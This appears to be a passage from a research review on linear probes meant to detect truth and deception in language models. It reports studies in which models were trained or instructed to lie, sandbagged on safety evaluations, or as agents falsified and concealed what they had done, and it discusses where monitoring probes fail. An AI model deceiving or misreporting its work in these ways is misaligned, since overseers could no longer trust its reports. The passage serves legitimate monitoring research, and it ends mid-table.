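The difference-of-means probe had higher retraction rates in most conditions, and the random vectors made it misclassify between 40% and 79% of the true statements it had previously classified correctly. It is so exposed because it relies on class means. As in the two-group example, relabelled examples pull the mean of the class they join towards their own mean, in proportion to their share of that class. With 2,768 true statements about cities and 1,752 invented ones, the mean of the "true" class moves 39% of the way to the mean of the invented statements. Every relabelled example contributes to this shift, however far it is from the boundary. A support vector machine depends mainly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so relabelling a distant group can have less effect on how it classifies the rest.

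In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found the same weakness in an experiment that did not change the labels. They wanted to know how well a model's judgment of one statement holds up alongside its other judgments. A model might rate "Oslo is in Norway" as highly as "Paris is in France", but its judgment about Oslo is more fragile if it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

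The experiment pairs each statement P that a probe classifies as true with every other statement x that the probe does not classify as false. A second probe then reads the activations for the sentence "Given x, P." The graded stability of P is the fraction of these pairings in which P's probability of being true stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of any statement that the first probe classifies as true.

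With sAwMIL on 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for words. Stability was somewhat related to the models' behaviour. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad paired statements with nearly equal probabilities and had a simulated user object three times to the model's answer. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the model's support for the less stable statement moved more on average, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11.

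A support vector machine trained on the last token gave broadly the same results as sAwMIL. The difference-of-means probe separated the domains less clearly and was less consistently linked to behaviour. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad cite earlier findings that this kind of probe becomes unstable when "neither" statements are added, because changing the included examples shifts the class averages. They also note that the method was not designed to produce probabilities for three classes, which could by itself explain some of the weakness.

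In relabelling experiments, the choice of probe can therefore matter as much as the choice of labels. The previous section showed that a difference-of-means probe handles random labelling mistakes well, but this depends on the mislabelled items being typical of their class. Statements about fictional places like Bikini Bottom aren't typical true statements, and random vectors are even less typical.

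### An earlier version found a much larger effect

An earlier version of Dies and colleagues' study of their P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth) framework covered 16 models and reported far more retractions for word definitions. When invented statements counted as true, the sAwMIL probes stopped identifying 3,233 of the 6,915 true definitions they had identified before, a retraction rate of 47%. The paper reported 32.7% because it divided by all true definitions, including those the baseline probes had missed. The corresponding rates were 2.3% for cities and 5.8% for medicine.

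The current version adds five larger models, but adding them can't explain the drop for words from 47% to between 5% and 6%. All 21 models together now have only 522 or 586 retractions, depending on the set of invented statements, while the 16 models in the earlier version had 3,233.

A more likely cause is the makeup of the "not true" class. The earlier version had one set of invented statements and moved the whole set to "true". A probe could then fit the new labels partly by detecting made-up words, which would lead it to reject real definitions. The current version has two sets and moves one at a time, so made-up words appear in both classes and detecting them no longer separates the two. Dies and colleagues did not test this explanation. The share of true definitions that the probes recognised before any relabelling also rose from 70% to 82% between versions, so the models, the fitting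 procedure or the data may account for part of the difference.

If the explanation is right, how much relabelling a group of examples damages a probe depends on whether similar examples keep the old label. If every medical conversation were relabelled from "harmless" to "harmful", a probe could use medical vocabulary as a sign of harm. That shortcut would work less well if only the conversations that raters dispute were relabelled, because other medical conversations would still be labelled harmless.

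The difference-of-means results also changed between versions. In the earlier version, counting fiction as true produced retraction rates of 24% for cities, 52% for medicine and 19% for words, whereas the invented statements never produced more than 3.3%. That fits how averages work, because the fictional statements were far from the factual ones in activation space in 14 of the 16 models, while the invented statements were close to them. In the current version, the invented statements produce higher retraction rates than the fictional ones. Which type has the larger effect therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training mixture, and isn't a settled fact about how models represent fiction.

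### Changing the prompt instead of the labels

Dies and colleagues also gave the models the same assumptions in a prompt that began with 100 of the relabelled statements. They then asked the models to classify a factually true statement as true, false or neither, and took the answer the model gave the highest probability. Retraction rates often exceeded 0.5, meaning that the models no longer labelled as true more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the list.

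In pooled counts from the 16-model version, a list of invented statements led to retraction rates of 59% for cities, 66% for medicine and 53% for words. A list of fictional statements led to rates of 43%, 60% and 45%. Dies and colleagues also tried shorter lists of 20 and 50 statements, and a baseline prompt that listed real truths, and the order of the conditions stayed largely the same.

The two tests differ too much to show that a model's internal representation of truth is steady and only its answers waver. Retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, while adding 100 statements to a prompt changes them. The retrained probe is also still trained on well over a thousand real truths labelled "true", whereas the prompt lists only fictional or invented statements. Many of the models were also poor at the task without the list. Together, the 16 models called only 61% of the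 true statements about cities true, 41% of those about medicine and 40% of those about words. Some of the changes in their answers may come from models that were close to guessing.

The prompting results matter for anyone who uses a probe on live conversations. A probe trained on isolated statements will be applied to statements in the middle of long exchanges, where the same sentence may produce different activations. The relabelling test holds the surrounding context constant.

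### Which truths are unstable

To see what the retracted statements had in common, Dies and colleagues grouped them by their activations. They gave each group to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, along with similar statements whose verdict had not changed. Claude proposed a theme for each group, and the researchers merged similar themes by hand.

Many of the themes concern obscure or technical content. Rare and archaic words such as "rooftree" came up in 19 of the 21 models, and technical terms such as the bacterial genus *Pseudomonas* in 18. Other themes concern names that can refer to more than one thing, such as Lima, a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. In medicine, the most widespread theme, found in 12 models, was treatments that are nearly right or right only with a qualification.

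A few themes resemble the disputes that divide human raters. "Geopolitical ambiguity" appeared in six models, for example in statements about a village in Guam. Guam is a United States territory, so which country the village is in depends on a convention. Five models had a theme of politically sensitive categories, such as whether the Taliban is a religious movement. In four, the unstable statements involved competing classifications that are both valid, such as calling the star Rigel a binary or a double star.

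These examples suggest that some statements near the boundary have labels that depend on which definition is used. They don't show how common such statements are, because the counts give the number of models in which a theme appeared, not the number of statements. Claude had also been told to look for ambiguity, rarity and technical language, among other things, so it is less surprising that it found them. The answer key labels all these statements as true, so the themes also can't show whether labels from raters who disagreed about the Taliban would produce different probes.

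### From invented cities to disputed claims

In the relabelling conditions, the labels change because the researchers chose a new rule, not because people disagree about statements such as where Norminsk is. In most conditions, no rater could hold that rule. The fictional and invented sets include negated statements, so counting all fiction as true makes it true both that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean and that it isn't.

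The condition limited to statements that are true in their story comes closest to a real dispute, because two careful raters could disagree about whether "true" covers "true in the story" without instructions on this point. When the labels switched from one reading to the other, the sAwMIL probes stopped recognising 1.8% of the truths they had previously recognised for cities, 2.0% for medicine and 4.9% for words. Leaving this kind of ambiguity unresolved therefore seems to do little harm to a probe's classification of ordinary facts.

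The theory also predicts the least change in verdicts on ordinary facts. In the two-group example, the two probes' verdicts differed only on the disputed items. The P-StaT equivalent of those items would be held-out fictional statements, which the retraction rate doesn't include. The rate could therefore be zero even if two probes gave opposite verdicts on every statement about Bikini Bottom.

A probe's direction can change a lot even when its retraction rate is low. In the 16-model version, Dies and colleagues compared the difference-of-means directions before and after relabelling, and for some models the two were nearly perpendicular in every condition. Yet when invented statements counted as true, the difference-of-means probe stopped recognising only 46 of the 9,770 true statements about cities that it had recognised before, totalled across all the models. Dies and colleagues treat these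 large turns as a flaw of the probe rather than a change in what the model represents. They did not compare the turns with those produced by a fresh sample of the same data, so sampling noise may account for some of the angle.

Models may also represent disputed claims differently from fictional ones. In most of the models, fictional statements form a separate cluster, which makes them easy for a probe to treat as a group. Disputed claims, such as which country a city belongs to, have the same form and vocabulary as undisputed ones and may not form a cluster. If they are scattered among ordinary claims, relabelling them would act more like random error and mostly shorten a difference-of-means direction, whereas if they share a recognisable feature, relabelling them would rotate it. Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims, along with facts that change over time, to later work.

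## Experiments that set two possible labels against each other

When researchers drop disputed items from a training set, two raters who disagree only about those items will have identical labels for the rest, so either rater's labels produce the same probe. To find out which rater's standard the probe matches, researchers have to test it on conflict cases, which are examples the two raters label differently.

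Suppose truth moves a statement's activation by a vector t, and being widely believed moves it by a vector s. If every true statement in the training set is widely believed and every false one is not, the difference of means is t + s. A true statement that few people believe differs from a popular falsehood by t − s, so their scores differ by

(t + s)·(t − s) = |t|² − |s|²

The probe scores an unpopular truth higher than a popular falsehood only if truth moves the activations further than popularity does. Suppose truth shifts them by t = (1, 0) and popularity by s = (0, 3), so the probe's direction is (1, 3). True statements in the training set are at (1, 3) and score 10, while false ones are at (0, 0) and score 0, so the probe separates them perfectly. But an unpopular truth at (1, 0) scores 1, and a popular falsehood at (0, 3) scores 9.

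The remedy is to add conflict cases to the training data and label them by truth. If all four combinations of truth and popularity are equally common, s contributes equally to both classes and cancels out, leaving t as the direction. The unpopular truth then scores 1 and the popular falsehood scores 0. This works only if someone can label the conflict cases correctly.

### Earlier work, 2023 to 2024

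Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that anyone could, in general, separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. They pointed out that a probe learns to predict the label, even where the label is wrong. On the data they used, a probe could have done well by detecting "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" or "accepted by the scientific community". Better examples can rule out some of these alternatives, but separating truth from common belief takes statements on which the two differ, and people often can't label those with confidence. One of their examples is the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief may score better than a probe for truth.

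They also tested one alternative that is easy to label, "true and contains no negation". Their probes for LLaMA 30B were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. One points from false to true for all statements, and the other from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum of the two, so the formula above applies with the general direction as t and the reversing one as s. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained this way, was 94% accurate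 on simple statements.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes track the correct answer or the model's output. They trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. On prompts without "Bob", the correct answer and the output agree, so a probe trained on those prompts could track either. On prompts with "Bob", probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

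Probes trained without labels have the same problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied one such method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for two opposite answers add up to one. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement equally well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the method and two simpler ones often sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods detected her opinion.

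A disagreement between a probe and a model's output is also weak evidence that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on three question sets, using the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one question set, where the probe also made many errors.

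### Correct answers that the model rejects

More recent work deliberately builds cases where the two labels conflict. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. Models tend to endorse their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so such a probe might detect endorsement instead of correctness.

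Lu used instruction-tuned versions of four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The models answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Lu then asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before this prompt, so the prompt could not affect them.

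Crossing correctness with self-judgment gives four cells. The counts are for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| | Model judges its answer correct | Model judges its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A: 2,139 | B: 168 |
| Answer is wrong | C: 1,719 | D: 588 |

The two labels conflict in cells B and C. Cell B holds correct answers that the model marks as wrong, and cell C holds wrong answers that it marks as correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197. A probe for correctness should score B above C, and a probe for self-judgment should do the reverse.

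Lu computed three directions from the cells' mean activations:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta compares answers the model endorsed with answers it rejected, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. W_truth compares correct answers with wrong ones, giving endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. W_mix compares correct answers the model endorsed with wrong answers it rejected, and it equals the sum of W_meta and W_truth. A probe trained only on those two groups of answers therefore contains both directions in full.

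Lu also fitted an ordinary difference-of-means probe to the correctness labels alone, training it on one subject and testing it on conflict cases from the other. The table gives the chance that the probe scored a wrong but endorsed answer above a correct but rejected one, averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on films | Trained on films, tested on mathematics |
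|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

A probe for correctness should score below 0.5 here. All eight values and their 95% intervals are above 0.5, so the probe followed the model's self-judgment in all eight cases.

Part of the reason is that the two labels are correlated. In the Qwen2.5-7B mathematics data, the model endorsed 93% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so the difference between the class means includes some of the difference between endorsed and rejected answers. But the correlation can't be the whole reason, because W_truth balances endorsed and rejected answers and still fails. Its AUROC for correctness on the other subject's conflict cases was between 0.167 and 0.441. Even on new questions from the subject it was trained on, it beat chance in only one of eight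 cases, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. W_meta's AUROC for self-judgment was between 0.572 and 0.928 across subjects.

A possible explanation for W_truth's failure is that a yes-or-no judgment doesn't record how strongly a model endorses an answer. Among the answers it endorses, the model may endorse the correct ones more strongly, and W_truth would then be detecting strength of endorsement rather than correctness.

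These probes contain some information about correctness. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four cells, scores along W_truth rose with both correctness and self-judgment, but the coefficients were smaller for correctness (0.10 to 0.23) than for self-judgment (0.35 to 0.69). Such a probe would look useful on answers where correctness and self-judgment agree, but it would mislead when the model endorses a wrong answer, which is when a monitor is most needed. Adjusting for the length of the answers and the probability the model assigned to them didn't remove the gap between W_meta and W_truth. The pattern was similar on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two standard question sets that Lu had not used to fit any direction.

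The results cover a narrow selection of questions. Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept only questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Lu then picked one of each at random and kept the pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for each answer. This reduced 5,549 mathematics problems to 362 for OLMo-3-7B, and 17,856 film questions to 912 for Qwen2.5-7B. Conflict cases make up 25% to 45% of the remaining answers, but that share doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. The selection also leaves out of training the questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. A correctness probe trained on a normal mix of questions might find a different direction.

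Self-judgment is also not the same as belief. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72% of the correct film answers in its sample, which could reflect a tendency to answer "No" to questions about obscure roles. Lu notes that familiarity, fluency and response tendencies may affect the judgment.

### Labels taken from the model's own predictions

Some researchers deliberately use the model's judgment as the label. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) sorts examples by the model's predictions instead of an answer key, to find directions for what the model treats as valid or true. The examples are syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is implausible.

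Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one. It also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Labels based on these predictions therefore mix validity with plausibility. At these error rates, roughly two-thirds of the arguments labelled "valid" have plausible conclusions, compared with a little over a third of those labelled "invalid". Both shares are about half when the labels come from the answer key.

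Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the difference-of-means directions for validity and plausibility had cosines of 0.48 to 0.64 in their two main models. The validity direction had much smaller cosines, between −0.17 and 0.13, with directions for two unrelated concepts. The mistaken labels could have moved the validity direction towards plausibility, as relabelling one recognisable kind of item does in theory. But when the models reasoned step by step, their predictions matched the answer key for 95% to 97% of the arguments, and the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions did not change significantly. Most of the overlap therefore probably comes from the activations and would remain with labels from the answer key.

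### A secret bit

Lu's two labels usually agree. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which they agree on every training example. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
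|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |

In the main version, the user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The code changes on every trial, so a probe can't find the prescribed answer just by detecting which letter the model will write.

A probe trained on ally trials cannot distinguish the secret bit from the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so the AUROC for the secret bit and the AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one. This is because swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair of trials into a wrongly ranked one, and ties count as half either way.

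Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time and lied to rivals on every trial. The probes were logistic regressions on the final layer's activations just before the model answered. On rival trials, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

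The successful probe trained on 700 trials instead of about 350, and its training data included labelled lies. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials could not have separated the labels, though, because they would have agreed on those trials too. A developer who has not yet caught a model lying may have no labelled lies to add.

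Aliased training does not always produce a reversed probe. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained with the same rewards, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. Their ally-trained probes still predicted the bit well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When a different training setup made Llama-3.1-8B lie reliably, its ally-trained probe was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.056.

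The layer also affects the results. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe worked well in earlier layers, but its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle-layer probes usually tracked the correct answer.

The probe trained on both kinds of trial can't have worked by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. As the table shows, the secret bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, a pattern that no such sum can reproduce. The activations must contain some other trace of the bit, but that trace may be copied from the system prompt, where the bit is written explicitly.

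To test this, Jayabahu had models work out the bit from the sizes of two queues and a rule such as "1 if P is holding fewer than Q". In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But the models in this version lied on only some of the rival trials, and three attempts to train selective lying with rewards failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore rests on one game with single-token answers and a bit stated in the prompt.

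A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added the direction from the probe trained on both kinds of trial to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to lie, the ally-trained direction affected the answers more, even though it was worse for reading the bit. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% depending on how much of it was added, compared with 37% to 52% for the other direction. Because each addition pushed every answer the same way, the experiment can't separate a change in the model's use of the bit from a general push towards answering "1".

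### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare probes across prompts or models must either refit the probe in each condition or use one frozen probe for all of them. Jayabahu tested both methods on a version of the game without letter codes. Fifteen system prompts told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand that it always lie. The frozen probe came from one prompt, and for each of the other 14, Jayabahu also trained a new probe on that prompt's ally trials.

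The refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which could suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of the bit, but the frozen probe's AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000. On the prompt with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so both would have passed the usual validation, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

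Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in scores. Under two of the prompts, it lied to rivals about 80% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar rates of lying, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs that allowed the comparison.

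A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a direction trained on both ally and rival trials with a stated bit to trials where Gemma had to infer the bit, the AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Freezing a probe tests whether the old direction still works, whereas refitting tests whether a working direction can be found from the new data. If only the refitted probe changes, the cause may be the fitting rather than the model.

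When two groups of raters label different conversations, the two resulting probes are trained on different labels and different activations. Having both groups label the same conversations keeps the activations fixed, so the difference between the probes comes from the labels.

### How often "told to lie" matches "lied"

Probes trained on instruction pairs have a similar ambiguity, because their label records the instruction and not whether the model lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree:

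γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of trials on which the model lies when told to be honest, and d_deceptive is the share on which it lies when told to deceive. The formula assumes that every answer is either true or false, that each instruction covers half the trials, and that the deceptive instruction always calls for a lie.

Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive. In 100 trials with each instruction, the labels agree on 95 honest trials and 70 deceptive ones, or 165 out of 200, so γ is 0.825. The labels conflict in the other 35 trials, where the model lies 5 times despite being told to be honest and refuses or fails to lie 30 times when told to deceive.

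A probe that perfectly detected the instruction and nothing else would still have an AUROC of 0.85 as a lie detector on these 200 trials. It would misclassify all 35 conflict cases, so its score on them would show that it was not detecting lies. Researchers can calculate γ from the two rates of lying alone, before training a probe.

In Jayabahu's game, γ depended on the model and the wording. It was 1 for Gemma-2-9B under the standard instructions, which the model always obeyed, so there were no conflict cases. It was 0.785 for Llama-3.1-8B, which lied on 11.8% of honest trials and 68.8% of deceptive ones. When the instructions only hinted at deception, Gemma lied on 3.8% of those trials, and γ was 0.519. The closer γ is to 1, the more trials a test needs. Jayabahu suggests at least 25 conflict cases, which takes about 143 trials on average at a γ of 0.825 and 500 at 0.95.

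Some designs make the test impossible at any sample size. In the one that Bajwa and Poesio followed, the model recites the same true sentence under both instructions, so it never lies and the label "lied" is always "no". The formula gives a γ of 0.5, but data without lies can't show whether a probe detects lying. Jayabahu built a version in which the inserted reply never mentioned the bit. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials with new wordings. Probes trained on instruction pairs have also scored well on some tests of actual deception, so the instruction can be a useful stand-in for deception, but a high score at recognising the instruction doesn't show that it is one.

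Even "lied" may be the wrong label for a deception monitor. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. The label "deceptive" fits those statements, but "false" does not.

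## Truth and deception probes trained on different data

Researchers often train a probe on one dataset and test it on another that uses the same label, such as "deception". If the probe does poorly on the second dataset, the two datasets may define deception differently. They usually also differ in topics, wording and prompts, and sometimes in the language model used. Any of these differences can make the probe less accurate, even when the label means the same thing in both datasets.

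### Deception probes on large and small models

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from two training sets, one using an instruction pair and the other using responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Their probe separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, it detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

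A probe of this kind also responds to things other than deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt it for Gemma-2-9B with the same instruction pair and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They cite an earlier test of a related classifier, which seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie. The example comes from a dataset that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The probe's AUROC on that dataset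 was 0.374, worse than chance.

The rebuilt probe also did poorly on sandbagging, with an AUROC of 0.518, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at least 0.96 on all their test sets. Both probes were trained on the same instructions, so the gap probably comes from differences in the models, their responses or the fitting.

An independent experiment in 2026 ran the same responses Apollo Research had released from the 70-billion-parameter Llama through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained one probe on role-playing, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the models' mean AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 cross-dataset tests, the mean was 0.468.

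Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 across five tests. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, which is still close to chance. Reversing the role-playing probes' scores would raise their AUROCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

These failures may be due mostly to the experiment's data rather than to the definition of deception. The role-playing examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that the probe relied on a shortcut in the format. The small models were also processing text that another model had written, so their activations may not contain any intention to deceive. The experiment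 shows that the recipe can fail on smaller models, but it did not test the 70-billion-parameter model, so it is compatible with the original result. One check on the method also fell just short of the minimum set in advance (0.9365 instead of 0.94).

Datasets that share the name "deception" can also label different things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and identifies their training data as the biggest difference between them. Some developers present their probes as deception detectors, but the probes in effect learned to detect lies. In the largest training set, which has 129,776 responses, a model is told to be honest or deceptive, answers questions about where cities are, and is asked "Did you lie?" after each answer. A probe trained on such answers is given no examples of misleading statements that are literally true.

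### How much depends on the instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues measured which choices in building a deception probe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, fact sets, layers and token selections. They then used analysis of variance to divide the differences in the probes' AUROCs among these four choices.

Suppose there are two instruction pairs and two sets of facts, which give four probes:

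| | Facts about animals | Facts about history |
|---|---|---|
| "Be honest" / "Be deceptive" | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| "State the truth" / "State the opposite" | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The overall mean AUROC is 0.71. Changing the instruction pair moves the AUROC 0.10 above or below the mean, and changing the facts moves it 0.01. Variance uses squared distances, so these contribute 0.01 and 0.0001, which means the instruction pair explains 99% of the variance and the facts explain 1%.

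In the real experiment, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and token selection 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% was unexplained. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%.

The small share for "training data" does not mean that any deception dataset would work. The 12 training sets differed in the topic and logical form of their facts, such as comparisons, negations and chains of inference, and one was a control with no facts. In every set, the label recorded the instruction. The researchers also cut the end of each response, as Bajwa and Poesio did, which limited how much the facts could affect the results. A factor's share of variance also depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Their instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, and varied much more in meaning than the facts did.

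Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The figures are equally consistent with probes that detect the instruction.

### Probes matched to a type of deception

If the instruction pair matters so much, a pair that describes a particular kind of deception might produce a better probe for that kind. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy by Druckman and Bjork and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each. For "overt lie", the deceptive instruction is to state the opposite of the fact. For "trick", it is to mislead without lying, by answering a slightly different question. Claude also wrote 34 general pairs, which express honesty and deception in different words.

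They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses:

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | in advance | 0.689 |
| Best general probe | highest average on 150 separate validation responses | 0.721 |
| Best matched probe | highest score on each test dataset | 0.797 |

The best general probe therefore gained 0.032 over the default, and the matched probes gained 0.108. But the researchers matched the probes by running all the taxonomy probes on a test dataset and reporting the highest result. A developer monitoring unlabelled conversations couldn't do this.

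Choosing the best probe after seeing the scores also exaggerates the gain, because some probes score well by luck. If 16 probes were equally good and each AUROC had an independent random error of about 0.03, the highest AUROC would on average be 0.05 above the rest. Real probes score the same responses, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is probably smaller.

Luck does not explain the whole gain. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe was the right match. The matched probe beat the default one in 12 of the 16 cases and was among the top three in eight, compared with three expected by chance. For these datasets, however, they prompted the model to commit the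 specific kind of deception. The results show that a probe can detect a similar instruction in new wording, but they leave open whether it would detect the same deception when nobody had asked for it.

Comparing instructed with spontaneous deception usually means changing the label source as well. For example, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labels instructed responses according to the prompt, but uses a language model to label spontaneous ones according to their content. If a probe transfers badly between the two, the cause could be the type of deception or the label source.

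Instructions with quite different meanings can also produce nearly the same probe, so how similar two definitions seem to a person is a poor guide to how similar their probes will be. Natarajan and colleagues compared the probes' scores on all the test responses and found that six probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. Many people would excuse a white lie told to spare someone's feelings but not a forgery, yet the two probes rank responses in much the same order. The scores from the "counterfeit" probe did not closely match those of any other probe, even though its instruction, to make up fake sources or evidence, is very close to the "forgery" instruction, to fabricate details or evidence.

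### From false claims to omissions

Widening a definition of deception adds positive examples to a dataset, and it can also change how researchers build the detector. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested both changes at once. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, and introduced pressures such as a broken file or an order from an authority. Another language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. It sorted deceptive reports into three types:

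- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. One agent deleted no emails but reported deleting all the eligible ones.
- Concealment is leaving out an important fact the agent knew, in a report that implies completeness. One agent added songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals it had also been asked to make, and reported only the additions.
- Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen.

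Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each type. The table shows their results on real transcripts from Gemini models, with their detection rates converted into counts.

| Target | Deceptive | Not deceptive | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
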